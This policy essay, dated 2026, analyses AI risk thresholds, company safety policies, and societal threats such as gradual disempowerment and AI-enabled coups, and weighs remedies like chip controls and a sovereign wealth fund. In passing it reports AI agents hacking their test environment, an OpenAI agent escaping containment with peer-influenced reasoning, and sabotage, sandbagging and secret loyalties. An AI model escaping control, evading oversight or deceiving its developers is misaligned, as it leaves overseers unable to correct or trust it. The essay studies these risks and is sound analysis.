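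Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to show that it was below the threshold. In February it said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

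METR's main assessment followed on November 5. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and had interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. This range is too wide to show whether the company had crossed a precise threshold. It supports the milder conclusion in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

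On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both can be true, because the document is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

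If the danger is that models improve their successors faster than people can follow, the right response to the finding was to monitor the AI agents doing the research closely and to have a way to slow or stop it. Anthropic's policy provides the monitoring. At this threshold the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for sabotage, assess its models' alignment systematically, and submit its risk reports to an outside reviewer. These plans match the threat well, but several are roadmap goals, which Anthropic calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic has a firm duty to complete an outside review of a heavily redacted report when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because it expects to cross it, that duty may not apply yet, although METR has in effect already done much of the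 review.

The policy does almost nothing to make Anthropic slow down. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only under certain conditions. One is clear evidence that it is ahead and no competitor is about to build a comparable model. Another is that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Neither seems likely while several labs have similar capabilities and disclose little. Anthropic did announce delays in November, including a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build others, but they were not part of the policy.

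In a November 2 filing, Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changing the policy to preserve human control (杨, 2026, in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). That change would fill the gap more directly than a speed limit, because it would keep a person involved when one model builds the next. But commercial pressure works against such a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making self-improving AI its core business plan.

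### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that starts from misalignment rather than adding it to a list of crimes. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

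The code addresses the first step in the misalignment chain, where training leaves a model with the wrong aim. Like other bare prohibitions, it works only as well as Microsoft can train models to obey it. The summer's incidents show how hard that could be. Claude's testers had told it that hacking was allowed, so a rule against working around restrictions might not have stopped it. Claude would also have needed a rule to treat its surroundings as real when it was unsure whether they were.

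Microsoft relies on more than the code. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that firms should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, 2026, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). Apollo gave the government much the same advice, and it works even if the training fails. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also sets thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control.

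### The companies' reply

Developers say that critics expect too much of these documents. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and handles others through its usage rules. On this view, a policy covering every worry a chief executive had voiced would be long and vague, and would commit the company to things it could not do.

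This is a good answer for dangers such as economic disruption, which no laboratory can prevent by changing its own model. It is much weaker for misalignment, because a developer decides which of its agents may access the training code and whether a test machine is connected to the internet. Requiring a danger to be measurable also tends to exclude dangers that the policies should cover. In 2025 OpenAI put self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards into a research category without thresholds, although these abilities are closest to the loss of control that its leaders describe.

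Anthropic's reason for not acting alone is stronger. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence over how the technology develops. That is an argument against a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply to monitoring internal agents or checking that a sandbox is closed. These measures are far less burdensome than a pause, and Anthropic could promise them whatever its competitors do.

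## Can rules for individual AI models address dangers to society as a whole?

A company can secure a sandbox or filter a request by changing its own systems. It can do much less about a labour market in which every employer can use the same model, or a government that no longer needs many people to carry out its orders. Most structural threats of this kind involve models that work as intended.

### Harm from models that work

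Competition can lead AI developers to drop safeguards even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose several companies sell similar models, and a safeguard adds to each one's expenses or delays its releases. If one company drops the safeguard and cuts prices or releases sooner, its rivals lose customers and drop theirs too. A model can then do harm that the safeguard would have prevented. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, reports that the classifiers that block bioweapon requests account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some Claude models. A company that spends $1 billion a year running such a model could save about $50 million by removing them, and Amodei worries that some companies will.

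Another chain of events involves work and income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The economy serves people largely because businesses need their work and want their spending. The chain has five steps. (1) AI becomes cheaper than people at most tasks. (2) Firms that keep their staff lose business to firms that use AI instead. (3) Income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centers. (4) Households have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what they want. (5) AI operators outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. The chain could also stop at the fourth step, with people living comfortably on government payments but no longer steering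 the economy.

Power could quickly become concentrated in a few hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. First, AI learns to do the work of soldiers and officials. Then a head of state or a company's chief gains AI systems that are loyal to him, perhaps secretly, or abilities that nobody else has. He no longer needs the people who might have refused his orders, so he takes power, and his opponents cannot remove him. Such a coup is also misuse, because someone is to blame for it, but it becomes possible because AI changes whom a ruler depends on.

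People could also lose power without a coup. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, governments hand administration, policing and legal work to AI, and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. The state then needs its citizens less as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so officials risk less by ignoring them. Elections continue but change little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue.

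Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Every feedback loop makes the danger worse, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, but they give little weight to the possibility that resistance succeeds. November's votes against data centers suggest that people will resist, though refusing a data center does not stop AI from replacing a town's accountants.

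### Testing the usual rules

Evaluations, alignment training and safety disclosure do very different amounts of good against these threats.

Compulsory evaluations match the competition threat well if a failed test blocks a release. A developer that dropped its bioweapon classifier would fail, so dropping it would no longer win customers. The rule applies to one model at a time, but it changes the competition because it binds every company. It protects only the safeguards that the tests cover, and only in countries that enforce it. Disclosure alone is much weaker. Even if every company honestly reported its shrinking precautions, each step in the chain could still happen unless customers cared enough to leave.

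None of the three rules stops the chain of harm that runs through work and income. An accounting model that cannot help with weapons, never deceives its users and comes with a 200-page safety report can still replace accountants. Alignment training may speed this up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Anthropic's safety work has also made its models more reliable and controllable, which is what most businesses want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from displaced workers to a gradual loss of control and concludes that society would have to manage much of the risk downstream, through how it adopts AI and meets people's needs.

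Evaluators could look for secret loyalties in models, and developers could train models to refuse to help overthrow a constitution, which would interrupt the second and third steps of the coup. But training a model simply to obey its operator would make the coup easier. The three rules do almost nothing to prevent the slow loss of political power, since each AI system in that chain may be doing honest, competent work for a government department.

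### Is alignment insufficient?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more broadly that people disagree about what AI should be aligned to, that nobody can guarantee a complex model will meet even a fixed target, and that aligned models can still produce bad results together.

The paper's claim about guarantees is weaker than its title. It relies heavily on worst-case results in computer science, such as a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it satisfies a given alignment property. But engineers still verify particular pieces of aircraft software despite such limits. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and adds that rare failures still matter when millions of people use a model. The risk of rare failures is a good reason to keep monitoring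 models after release, but it does not show that alignment research will fail.

The case for structural threats depends on the last claim, which Großmann sums up as "alignment does not compose". The experiments offered for it are suggestive but not conclusive. In one, by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although the underlying models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The same limit applies to the July escape, in which one OpenAI agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Peer pressure among agents is worrying, but these agents were already misaligned.

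A simple calculation supports the claim even without those experiments. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend a month on safety testing. If both test, each earns 3. If only one tests, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. If neither tests, each earns 2. An AI adviser that faithfully serves its company's profits will recommend skipping the tests, because skipping earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Both companies follow the advice and end up with 2, and the public gets two untested models, even though each adviser did exactly what its owner wanted.

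However, the result depends on what the advisers are aligned to. Advisers that gave weight to public safety, or helped the companies reach a binding agreement, could produce the better outcome. Großmann's first claim matters here, because somebody has to decide how far a model should put the public ahead of its customer. Companies would also have a reason to buy a more obedient model from someone else. Alignment to broad human interests could therefore reduce structural threats, but competition discourages developers from selling such models.

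A program can also do harm by affecting the data it receives. Großmann borrows an example from research on predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, police record crimes only where they patrol, and a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The first district patrolled will have the first recorded crimes, so the program will send every later patrol there and neglect the other district, even though the records are accurate and the program follows its instructions.

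A common reply is that capable, aligned AI would warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. It might well, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But if an employer no longer needs a worker, learning this from an excellent adviser does not give her back any power over the employer. Advice helps most while people still have votes that matter and work they can withhold.

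### Amodei's five dangers

Amodei's two policy essays of 2026 are unusually easy to test because they discuss each danger separately. The January essay lists five dangers and gives defences for each. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, calls for stronger laws. The table combines both essays.

| Danger | Main measures | What they could stop | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against people | Character training, research into models' inner workings, monitoring; outside tests and a government power to block release | Bad aims in training; release of a model that fails | Harm inside the laboratory before release |
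| Terrorism with AI's help | Classifiers, DNA screening, vaccines, air purification; the same tests | The model's help, the DNA purchase, the spread of disease | Attackers who avoid both the filter and the supplier |
| Governments or companies seizing power | No chips for China; AI for democracies' defence; legal control of autonomous weapons; limits on surveillance | A ruler's access to AI, or his independence from people who might refuse | A government unwilling to limit itself |
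| Lost work and concentrated wealth | Better data, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff, income support, higher taxes | Some layoffs; poverty after layoffs | Workers' lost bargaining power |
| Side effects of rapid progress | Good values in models; help from AI itself | Some unhealthy uses of AI | Most of the danger |

The remedy fits the threat best in the terrorism pair, because its measures act at several steps and the others may still work if one fails. The June proposal also improves on the first pair. In January, Amodei mainly wanted companies to disclose what they did, but in June he asked for compulsory outside tests that could keep a model off the market. The tests cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. A power to block "deployment" is poorly suited to automated research, because a company can use a model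 to speed up research without ever selling it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could let a ruler seize power without other people's cooperation, and several proposed measures address that danger directly. Amodei suggests that a court or legal panel should have access to an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that governments should not use such weapons at home. Either rule would make a ruler depend on other people again. Amodei would also give anyone facing government action the right to AI as capable as the government's. People could then at least understand and contest automated decisions, which addresses one way they might slowly lose power. The weakness of these limits is that governments would have to adopt them before they were tempted to break them.

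Amodei acknowledges the limits of his January measures on work, calling them "ways to buy time" and saying that a response must address meaning and purpose as well as income. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse job, suits a temporary shock but does little if there are no jobs left to take. Amodei also fears that great fortunes will control politics once ordinary people lose their economic leverage. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP, equivalent to some $600 billion today, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January. Taxes would reduce such fortunes, but philanthropy, which Amodei also recommends, leaves their owners with much of their power because they decide which public problems to solve.

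The fifth threat has almost no matching remedy. In January, Amodei worries that a century of scientific progress within a decade could destabilise society. In June, he asks for faster drug approvals so that regulators don't hold progress back. Faster approvals would save lives and might help against a biological attack, but they would also make the changes he worries about arrive sooner.

Kahn accepts Amodei's sincerity but notes that the remedies suit Anthropic's position in the market. The January essay presents Claude's constitution as a protection against several dangers, and the constitution also sets Anthropic's models apart from competitors'. Quartz was sharper, describing a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and an established company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new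 one. But Amodei also supports taxes aimed at AI companies, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The criticism is a good reason to check the constitution's effects independently, but a measure that benefits Anthropic may still prevent the harm it targets.

Amodei thinks much of the public backlash against AI targets things that are not real problems, such as data centers' use of water. He also thinks proposed remedies such as data center bans and "poorly designed wealth taxes" would not address the real concerns.

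### Do chip controls buy time for safety?

Amodei says that refusing to sell chips, chipmaking tools and data centers to China's government is perhaps "the most important single action we can take". These controls limit the hardware for building a model, whereas the June 12 order cut off people using a finished one. In June he supported two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step toward tighter controls.

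The controls are meant to serve two purposes, one of which is to keep an authoritarian government from using powerful AI to repress its citizens or dominate other countries. They match this threat because they restrict that government's access to the technology, although they don't remove the surveillance systems China already runs. They also don't address the threat of a democratic government or a company seizing power.

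The other job is to make AI development safer. Amodei argues that slowing authoritarian countries gives democracies a "buffer" that they can use to build AI more carefully. The size of the buffer depends on how quickly efficiency improves. If it improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a country with one-sixth of its rival's computing power reaches the same capability about a year later. Halving a country's computing power delays it by only four to five months (ln 2 / ln 6 of a year). This assumes both countries have equally good methods. The delay would be longer if the shortage also held back the weaker country's experiments, and shorter if that country could copy the leader's results.

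Export controls don't make American developers spend that time on safety. Even if every chip seller obeyed them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with one another, and competition could still wear down safety through the same steps. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. The law would slow the companies, and the controls would keep them from losing their lead as a result. Congress has not yet passed such a law, so for now no rule governs how companies use the time the controls provide. By September, in his essay on pacing, Amodei was also asking developers to slow down.

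Critics of the controls fear that they intensify the AI race. A Chinese government that believes the United States wants to hold it back has more reason to build its own chips, treat AI as a contest and refuse inspections. American companies can then point to China's efforts when they oppose safety rules at home. Supporters can answer that China would want its own chips anyway, and that the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement. This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. The objection is strongest against plans that need China's cooperation, such as a shared halt with inspectors. Amodei is generally sceptical of such cooperation, except perhaps against biological weapons, so in his own view he gives up less by supporting the controls.

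*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that the United States should focus on whether a country is aggressive abroad rather than on whether its government is autocratic. It also notes that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. This weakens the case for controls as protection against conquest. It matters less to the safety case for controls, because a hurried laboratory can lose control of a model whatever its government's foreign policy.

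### Remedies for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that act on institutions instead of models. Governments could track AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They could also require that humans make certain critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support human work. These measures would interrupt the right steps, but the researchers expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule sacrifices, the greater the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

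The most ambitious American proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI-related activities, including data centers, AI services and advanced robotics, according to The Trusted Professional. Newsday reports that companies reaching the threshold later would also have to pay. For companies with other businesses, the public would own a share only of the AI business, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion.

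This remedy directly addresses the shift of income from workers to owners by making the public an owner. It works even if every model is perfectly safe, and it doesn't depend on predicting which jobs will disappear. The payments would be small compared with a salary, though. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 4 percent a year, it would distribute $280 billion, or a little over $800 for each of about 340 million Americans. The payments would grow if AI companies did, and shrink if they failed. A fund that owns half of a company takes half of the loss when the company's value falls. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the stock.

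The bill would also create a seven-member commission to use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's office. Because the commission would vote in every large American AI company, it could push all of them to keep a safeguard that none would keep alone, though it would have no power over Chinese developers. It might do more against the competition threat than against job losses, which the payments would soften but not prevent.

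The fund would also give seven people great influence over the whole American industry. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. These checks make capture harder, but a president with a loyal Congress could get past them. The fund would then have concentrated power in a few hands, which is the danger *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

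Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper problem with redistribution through the state. If people live on payments from AI wealth instead of paying taxes on their wages, the government depends on them less and they depend on it more. Redistribution therefore solves the economic problem by relying more heavily on politics. Sanders's office cites Norway and Alaska as models, but both built their funds on oil income, which Kulveit and colleagues use as a cautionary example. Norway has stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay taxes. A fund might be safe in a country like that but riskier in one whose citizens have lost their jobs.

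The fund would also give the government a large financial interest in AI companies' success. If Congress passed both the fund and Sanders's ban on superintelligence, the ban's pause on advanced development would probably lower the value of the stock meant to pay the public.

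## Why do threats and remedies come apart?

Sanders presumably did not intend his ban to shrink his fund. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have long studied how proposals come to mismatch the problems they are supposed to solve, mostly without AI in mind. Their explanations lead to different predictions, so the AI cases can help us judge between them.

### Solutions that wait for problems

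In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argued that problems, solutions and people arrive separately in some organisations. Their examples included universities, whose members have inconsistent goals, do not understand how their own methods produce results, and drift in and out of decisions. Each decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever they have to hand. A solution is somebody's product, "an answer actively looking for a question". They therefore thought it was often inaccurate to describe decision-making as most people imagine it, with a government noticing a problem and then looking for a solution.

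They built a computer simulation with ten decisions, twenty problems and ten participants who had limited energy. Problems and participants move to whichever decision looks closest to completion. A decision is made once participants have spent as much energy on it as all its attached problems require. Suppose two problems each require 2.2 units, so the decision needs 4.4, and participants have supplied 3. If both problems then move to another decision, the first needs no more energy and is made without solving either problem. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten decisions and left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Important decisions solved problems less often than unimportant ones.

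The simulation results provide little evidence for or against the model's most famous idea, that people who already have a solution look for a problem to attach it to. To keep the simulation simple, Cohen and colleagues included only the rate at which solutions arrive and no particular solutions, so the simulation leaves out that search.

John Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policies and politics run in separate streams, and a brief "policy window" sometimes lets someone join them. Specialists may spend years preparing for such a window. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon describes them trying out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and says that people also promote solutions to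 keep their jobs or expand their units. The Policy & Politics blog's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) advises advocates to have a solution ready and then "chase problems", because it is too late to produce one once people have noticed a problem.

If Kingdon is right, many remedies should be older than the threats their backers now cite. DNA suppliers had screening software long before chatbots could answer questions about virology. Restrictions on data centers also had supporters who cared about water and electricity bills rather than extinction. Kingdon's theory explains how a remedy can already be available when a threat appears, but a remedy that was ready early can still be the right one. Screening fits the threat of a bioweapon much better than a construction halt fits the threat of extinction.

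Sanders's second bill is some evidence against the theory, because a senator who only wanted new uses for a data center moratorium would not have needed to write a separate ban on superintelligence six months later.

The executive branch looks more like one of Cohen's universities. Trump's AI task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). People also come and go quickly. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, lost his post at CAISI after days, and Chris Fall replaced him (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

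### The powers already on the books

An official in a hurry has to use existing legal powers, and the resulting measure will have the same limits as those powers. The clearest case is the June 12 order, which covered only foreigners because export law does. The DNA policy is similar, because the White House can attach conditions to federal grants without asking Congress but cannot regulate private buyers that way.

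Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe a broader habit, the "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure because they have law for those things. This could explain why so many AI rules begin at release, as in Sanders's moratorium bill. Product law mostly concerns what a company puts on the market, and a model that escapes from a laboratory is not yet a product. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that reasoning by analogy is normal and often works. They propose treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and companies, which is much more contentious than their diagnosis.

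Existing powers explain less about the remedies that legislatures choose, because legislatures can create new powers. When California required disclosure in SB 53, it did not lack the authority to require more, since its legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. The constitution still limits what legislators can require, and Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argued that SB 1047 probably violated the First Amendment, among other laws. If legislators softened their requirements for that reason, their legal advice would show it, but when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its focus on large models.

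The federal government had also given up some of its own tools. In January 2025 Trump rescinded a scheme under which the Commerce Department collected the results of adversarial tests on powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that Trump's order of June 2, 2026 then ruled out being read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later officials wanted a model off the market. The old scheme might have given them better evidence about whether they needed to withdraw it, though it would not have given them the power to do so.

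In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, Adam Thierer gives a less charitable explanation, that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". If so, the hacking risk was a pretext, which would explain why the order fit it poorly. Two later events count against this explanation, though neither rules out hostility as one motive among several. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, and the government also asked OpenAI, a company it was not fighting in court, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the administration as intervening case by case without clear rules, which makes favouritism hard to prove or disprove.

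### What Mythos changed

On March 20, 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely alone. Anthropic announced Mythos 18 days later, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. By early May the administration was considering government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models should be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The June 2 order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

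Kingdon's framework allows for this. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in the framework, a major event can make the public and officials see something as a problem. An event also tends to draw attention to one kind of danger. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, so officials focused on hacking. Goldman notes that they spoke much more about immediate national security risks than about existential danger. People who had warned for years about loss of control got a testing programme designed for a different threat.

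The shift probably had other causes besides Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* names Mythos as what had changed, but The Week's *AI* lists it as the first of three causes.

Mythos also did not determine how strong the response would be. According to Koonin, Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June order, saying that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Chatham House says the period for government testing reportedly fell from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Lobbying therefore weakened the remedy, but it still addressed the right danger, because testing would still take place before hackers can get the model.

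An event can also lead someone to propose a remedy that fits the threat better. Just Security reports that when Amodei moved from proposing disclosure to proposing compulsory outside tests in June, he called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models. The tests he proposed were not limited to hacking, so Mythos does not seem to have narrowed his view as it narrowed the government's.

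### What governments pay attention to

Governance documents covered AI risks unevenly before Mythos too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* used a language model to rate how well more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents covered each of a list of AI risks. The documents came from a collection as it stood on March 23, two weeks before the Mythos announcement. The most widely covered risks were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

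Experts would rank these differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts thought that if governments and companies added no new precautions, the most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and competition a 16.6 percent chance. These figures are averages of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and don't establish how large any threat is. Still, centralised power, which the experts placed among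 the five most severe risks, was also one of the five that the documents covered least.

TechTarget's explanation is that security threats fit existing frameworks, and that officials can easily identify them and decide who is responsible. Lost jobs and concentrated power come from many decisions by many organisations, so they are harder to measure and nobody is clearly responsible for them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a general version of this argument in 1991. If an employer rewards a worker only for the tasks it can measure, the worker neglects the others. By the same logic, a company that regulators judge on weapons tests will concentrate on those tests.

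Company policies bear this out in places, such as OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable and xAI's former limit on dishonesty.

Measurability explains the map of documents less well. Environmental harm is near the bottom of the list, even though a utility can meter a data center's electricity and water, while transparency is near the top despite being hard to measure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests other reasons, including how long people have discussed a topic and how closely it resembles something regulators already handle. But environmental law is well established, so these reasons don't easily explain why environmental harm ranks so low. A likelier reason is that the collection includes only documents that directly address AI, which would exclude a water permit for a data center.

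The prominence of security is also less significant than it looks, because the top category concerns attacks on AI systems, such as stealing their data or tricking them. Using AI to attack a bank falls under a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks, which is not among the five best covered. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The language model also tended to find coverage wherever a text used the vocabulary of governance, which could have inflated the score for governance failures.

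*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result with a different method. Its author scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks had almost no coverage. Companies' voluntary policies covered the risks from frontier models best. One person's scores are a weak basis for a ranking, but the gap for economic threats appears in both exercises.

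### Agreement without a shared reason

A mismatch can also arise because people who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular decision, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). One person may want to protect an endangered species because it may yield medicines, and another because humans have no right to destroy it. They can support the same law if neither insists on writing their own reason into it.

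Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers had split into two camps that often dismissed each other, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about far more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the split weakened both camps, and that they should cooperate on policies each could support for its own reasons.

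A measure backed by a coalition may suit only some of its supporters. Sanders's data center moratorium is a good remedy for voters who fear higher electricity bills but a poor one for those who fear extinction. Critics who say that the remedy does not fit "the" threat wrongly assume that all its supporters have the same reason for backing it.

It is harder to show what individual members think. Rinehart met with AI safety advocates about a dozen times before August 2024 and found that existential risk was "the prime motivator for nearly everyone". In public, a supporter of SB 1047 from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm also spoke of building public trust so that the industry could reach its potential. The bill's definition of critical harm also covered damage far short of extinction, so a legislator could vote for it out of concern about cyberattacks on power stations without considering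 whether AI might kill everyone.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sunstein's allies are all sincere. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, was interested in alliances where some members are after money. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that stop shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed competition from shops on Sundays. The laws were also easy for officials to administer, but they had an obvious flaw as a remedy for drinking, since people could still drink on Sunday even if every shop obeyed.

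Critics of the AI companies see the same alliance. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Wimbish and Dayen also point to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to write the industry's standards. On this view, people who sincerely fear extinction make the moral case, and the largest companies get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

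Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and that Anthropic has no reason to hurt start-ups because so many of them are its customers. This answers the accusation about start-ups well, but it is a weaker answer to the milder charge that big companies prefer duties they already fulfil. A law like New York's RAISE Act requires little of them beyond what they already do, and they can cite it as a reason not to pass a stricter law.

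However, the industry's interests vary. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) recounts that by June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. After initially wanting no rules, they wanted predictable ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked California for a tougher law in 2026.

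In the DNA letter, AI executives asked for compulsory duties on another industry. Koonin observes that they did not address whether biosecurity rules should also apply to AI firms. Yandle would have expected that, yet the remedy fits the threat well. People can profit from a remedy that works, but a company's interest is still a reason to read the details of its proposal closely and to ask which other measures it left out.

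### Naming a problem and naming a solution

In the sociology of protest, *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) distinguishes *diagnostic framing*, which identifies a problem and who is to blame, from *prognostic framing*, which proposes what to do. It also describes *motivational framing*, which gives people a reason to join in. Critics of AI policy often conflate the first two. A diagnosis narrows the range of sensible remedies but doesn't determine which one to adopt, and groups within a movement often differ mainly over the remedy.

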